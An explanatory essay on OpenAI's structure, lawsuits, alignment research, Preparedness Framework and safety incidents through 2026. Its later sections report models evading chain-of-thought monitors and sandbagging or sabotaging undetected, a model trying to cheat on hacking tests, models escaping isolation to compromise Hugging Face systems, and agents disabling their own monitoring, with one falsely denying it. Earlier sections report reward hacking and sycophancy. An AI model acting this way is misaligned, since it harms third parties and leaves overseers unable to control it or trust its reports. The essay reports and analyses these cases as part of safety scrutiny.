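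In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the non-profit "remains in control of the for-profit". The non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, does have formal control, since it appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so most Foundation directors oversee a board they belong to. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance".

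At the outset, Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board, which he observes. He chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promised that a second director would move to the same position within a year. In November 2026, shortly after that year ended, the page still described the move as a future step, though OpenAI may not have updated it.

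The profit cap has gone, and all shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, and Microsoft had roughly 27%. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Taylor argues that the change gives the non-profit major resources before AGI arrives, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks. But *Planning for AGI and beyond* had described the cap as a safety measure that removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous in the process. The Foundation's gain is real, but it doesn't replace that restraint on investors.

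Musk sued to reverse OpenAI's change into a for-profit business. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and he asked for $150 billion to go to charity (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he couldn't have sole control (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

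On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

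### Proposals for control from outside

Altman testified at the trial that he and the other founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. In an April 2026 post on his personal blog, quoted by Desmarais, Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. But sharing products widely doesn't settle who may decide to build a more powerful system, a question OpenAI has addressed in a separate series of posts.

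In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI called independent audits before release important and said the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Three months later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), proposing an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The body would cover projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect their systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year.

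They wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, so that companies and open-source projects could work freely. They also argued against trying to prevent superintelligence altogether. Their reasons were that the cost of building it was falling every year, more people were trying, and stopping them would take something like a global surveillance regime, which itself might not work.

OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* in November 2025. According to Rediff (2025), the post warned that it was possible "the fundamental socioeconomic contract will have to change". Rediff also reports that OpenAI wanted empirical research on safety and alignment to inform global decisions. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes the post as a plea for precaution.

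By September 2026 Pachocki was more urgent, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted companies' own safety commitments to become mandatory conditions for further development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

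He also said OpenAI was still working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development, because he thought it was the only way to stay at the frontier of research. He added that this didn't make a great acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole. By his account, competition pushes OpenAI to do things it might not recommend to everyone, which is a serious argument for common rules. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed compatible national and international standards, shared measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead.

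OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains how these limits would work. Laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

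Altman and Brockman wrote that "we would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had stressed how hard and risky it would be to stop anyone from building it. The emphasis has changed a great deal, although the statements are compatible, since the earlier one is about what the world could enforce and the later one is about what OpenAI would do.

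Constantin points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI does suggest using perplexity, a measure of text prediction on which it had just published its own record. But it is hard to see how a perplexity score would convert into a distance from human ability, which the limit is meant to control.

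OpenAI argues that without shared rules careful laboratories fall behind, and it says that its own pause in September set it back against its competitors. This explains why it wants other companies to be bound too, but not why it gave no starting figure for them to negotiate over. Downes's verdict is fair to the November post, because nobody can break a limit that has no number. It is a little harsh on OpenAI's position as a whole, because Pachocki had listed possible enforcers in September.

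In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill with some of these features. The bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo yearly independent audits. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

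By June 2026 OpenAI had come to support some state laws. Its policy agenda backs California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for developers that fail in their duties. OpenAI also asks Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. It wants a comprehensive federal law, once in place, to override state laws on the same risks. This preference for federal rules is consistent with Kwon's letter. In 2024, however, no such federal law existed, so OpenAI was opposing compulsory audits eighteen months after calling independent audits important.

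## Safety: research plans, pledges and release rules

OpenAI's site uses "safety" for three kinds of work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as intended, including future systems more capable than people. Rules on catastrophic risk are meant to stop a model from, for example, helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Everyday safety concerns how products such as ChatGPT treat their users. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, since a model can be polite to users and still break into a computer during a test.

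### Alignment research and the Superalignment team

A program that learns by trial and reward needs a score to maximise, but people find it hard to express what they want as a score. OpenAI's early alignment work started from this difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that fitted those choices. If two clips score *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂). The robot then practised to raise its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

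Developers later used the same method to train chatbots. OpenAI's 2017 post also described the method's main weakness. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People can reward only what they can judge, and they will find it harder to judge the work of systems that know more than they do.

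*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person picks the winner. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than finding the truth alone. In their test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The experiment supports the idea in a very simple setting with a program as the judge, but it provides little evidence about whether a person could follow a debate over a long piece of code.

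*Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) set out a three-part plan: train AI with human feedback, train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and train AI to do alignment research. OpenAI acknowledged that no known solution would keep working however capable systems became. It also raised the most serious objection to the plan, that the least capable model able to help much with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it were misaligned.

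In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to carry out the third part. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it with large amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years.

The team's best-known result came that December. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model supervising a strong one as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained GPT-4 on those labels and measured how much of its ability survived the poor teaching:

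share of gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and *C* is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If *W* is 60%, *S* is 84% and *C* is 90%, the strong model has recovered 24 of the 30 points between *W* and *C*, or 80%.

On language tasks, plain training recovered about half the gap. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers trained GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over the labels. But plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. The comparison with superintelligence is also imperfect, because GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing relevant to these tasks, and a future model might be better at copying its supervisors'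 mistakes.

### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Secured to date" limits the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, for example, that was 100 units and OpenAI went on to use 1,000 units over the four years, the team would get 20 units, or 2% of what the company used. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have expected 200 units.

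The team apparently didn't get the smaller amount either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said its computing budget never came close to 20% of the July 2023 total and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more capacity. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% to 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

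The sources were anonymous. Five said the trouble got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. Leike supported the main point under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The team meant to receive the computing power no longer existed, so it is a weak defence to say that, read strictly, the pledge gave OpenAI three more years to deliver it, unless OpenAI can show that it gave the same amount to alignment work elsewhere. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They emphasised rigorous testing, which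 Kahn interprets as a move from theoretical work on future systems to checking models already in development.

### Release rules for dangerous models

OpenAI had published rules for that kind of checking in December 2023, in a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The framework covered cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would score each model from low to critical in every category, both with and without safeguards.

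| Level | December 2023 (score with safeguards) | April 2025 (capability of the model itself) |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Release allowed | Levels dropped |
| High | No release, but development may continue | Release only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | No release and no further development | Such safeguards during development too; development halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

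The first version drew some praise. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* approved of its frequent testing, since a model's risks can change with a small increase in computing power, and of its "safety drills" to test the company's response to an emergency. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first praised the public commitments that tied development to test results, but its writer later withdrew most of the praise because the danger thresholds seemed far too high. Such rules take effect only when a model crosses a threshold, so the height of the thresholds matters as much as the rules.

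OpenAI announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The change is smaller than Goldman and Kahn (2025) suggest in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, which reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to release anything above medium. The old rule already allowed OpenAI to release a model with High abilities if its score fell to medium once safeguards were added. OpenAI's new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the old practice of re-running ability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and requires a report on how well each safeguard works. That is probably a better way to assess safeguards, but it relies on judgement instead of a score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review of the new version, complains that it is "very unclear what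 level of assurance would suffice".

The company's leaders make that judgement. They appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations, and they can decide without it. A board committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose). The update does exempt most fine-tuned versions of models below the High level, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. OpenAI also replaced the safety drills with continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

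The removal of persuasion drew more objections. OpenAI now tracks only dangers that meet five tests, including severity, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It said persuasion didn't qualify and would be handled through the Model Spec, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of European rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, covers "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and still prefers to watch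 for manipulation after release.

Another new clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, said this meant that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute spoke of a race to the bottom. The conditions answer part of that criticism, since OpenAI can't simply match a careless competitor, but it is easy to be safer than a rival with almost no safeguards. Also, once a dangerous system is available, each further release adds little to the total risk, so several companies could each loosen their rules slightly and truthfully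 say that they had barely increased it.

### Testing the rules on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI appears to have published no later version, which leaves the April 2025 text in force. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will keep using that text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the text, the Preparedness team, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

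OpenAI gave its first Critical rating under the framework in September 2026, to a model called Astra. The rating was for cybersecurity, where a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

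Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed development but did not stop all of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Many other Astra workloads were delayed until more secure computing environments were available, but some training and evaluation continued in environments that already met the new requirements. The large run restarted on 28 August.

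Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the condition for continuing. The framework still has no Critical standard, and OpenAI described those requirements in blog posts, partly as examples. OpenAI could argue that the requirements were the missing standard, and that work meeting them was therefore allowed. They were substantial, and included stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

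OpenAI clearly missed another expectation. In 2025 it wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it said it was going to revise the document, then rated and released Astra under the old version. Most of that version dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). "We expect" is weaker than a promise, but the purpose of the update was to have the rules ready before the model.

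The other requirement was that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI said they did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as programs that check requests and replies, would have to catch the rest. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the simulations in which it had been told to develop exploits, while Astra never tried to cheat.

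OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught.

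OpenAI points out that these were tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But some of that drop might come from misconduct that the monitors missed, because the model had also become better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. The cheating test is stronger evidence because it measured what the model tried to do. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests after the release and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card.

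OpenAI has since given GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating. There is still no published standard against which to compare that model's safeguards.

### Everyday behaviour and the Model Spec

For ordinary conversations, OpenAI relies on the Model Spec, which it first published as a draft in May 2024. The draft had broad objectives, such as helping users and benefiting humanity, along with firm rules and a set of defaults that customers could change. It also ranked OpenAI's rules above the instructions of a developer building a product on the model, and the developer's instructions above the user's. If a shop told its chatbot to discuss only the shop's goods, the chatbot should politely decline to help a customer with homework.

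The February 2025 version included a section against sycophancy, which said that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them. But on 25 April OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

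The second post, from 2 May, is unusually frank. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model because the trial users liked it. It called that decision "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

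As with the robot hand of 2017, the model learned to produce what people would approve of instead of what they needed. The episode also shows a strength and a weakness of iterative deployment. OpenAI found and reversed the mistake within days, but only after releasing the model to the public, including people who came to ChatGPT for personal advice. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattery, but OpenAI had not checked whether the new model followed it.

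On 29 October 2026 OpenAI announced a reorganised Model Spec, based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundational value, means that a model should serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and should normally treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The change may well produce better behaviour in unforeseen situations, but it also makes violations harder to identify, since it is easier to show that a model broke a specific rule than that it showed too little care.

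### Misconduct by agents and the September pause

The most serious known failure of OpenAI's safeguards happened in July 2026, during an internal test of models' hacking abilities with some protections turned down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

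OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July and published its report on 26 August, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release mainly caused the incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations.

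OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, customers were using models under tighter control than some of the models inside OpenAI.

Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described on 18 August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Detection had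 improved a great deal since July, but if OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most serious kind, the response seems to have missed the 30-minute standard by a wide margin.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety precautions before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be "safety cases", the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

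OpenAI has also published smaller cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October. Most were from May or June, so the public often learned of them months later. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence could explain why an agent removes an obstacle to its task, but it doesn't obviously explain the false denial.

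OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Its own deadline for Superalignment was eight months away. For now, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, together with a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
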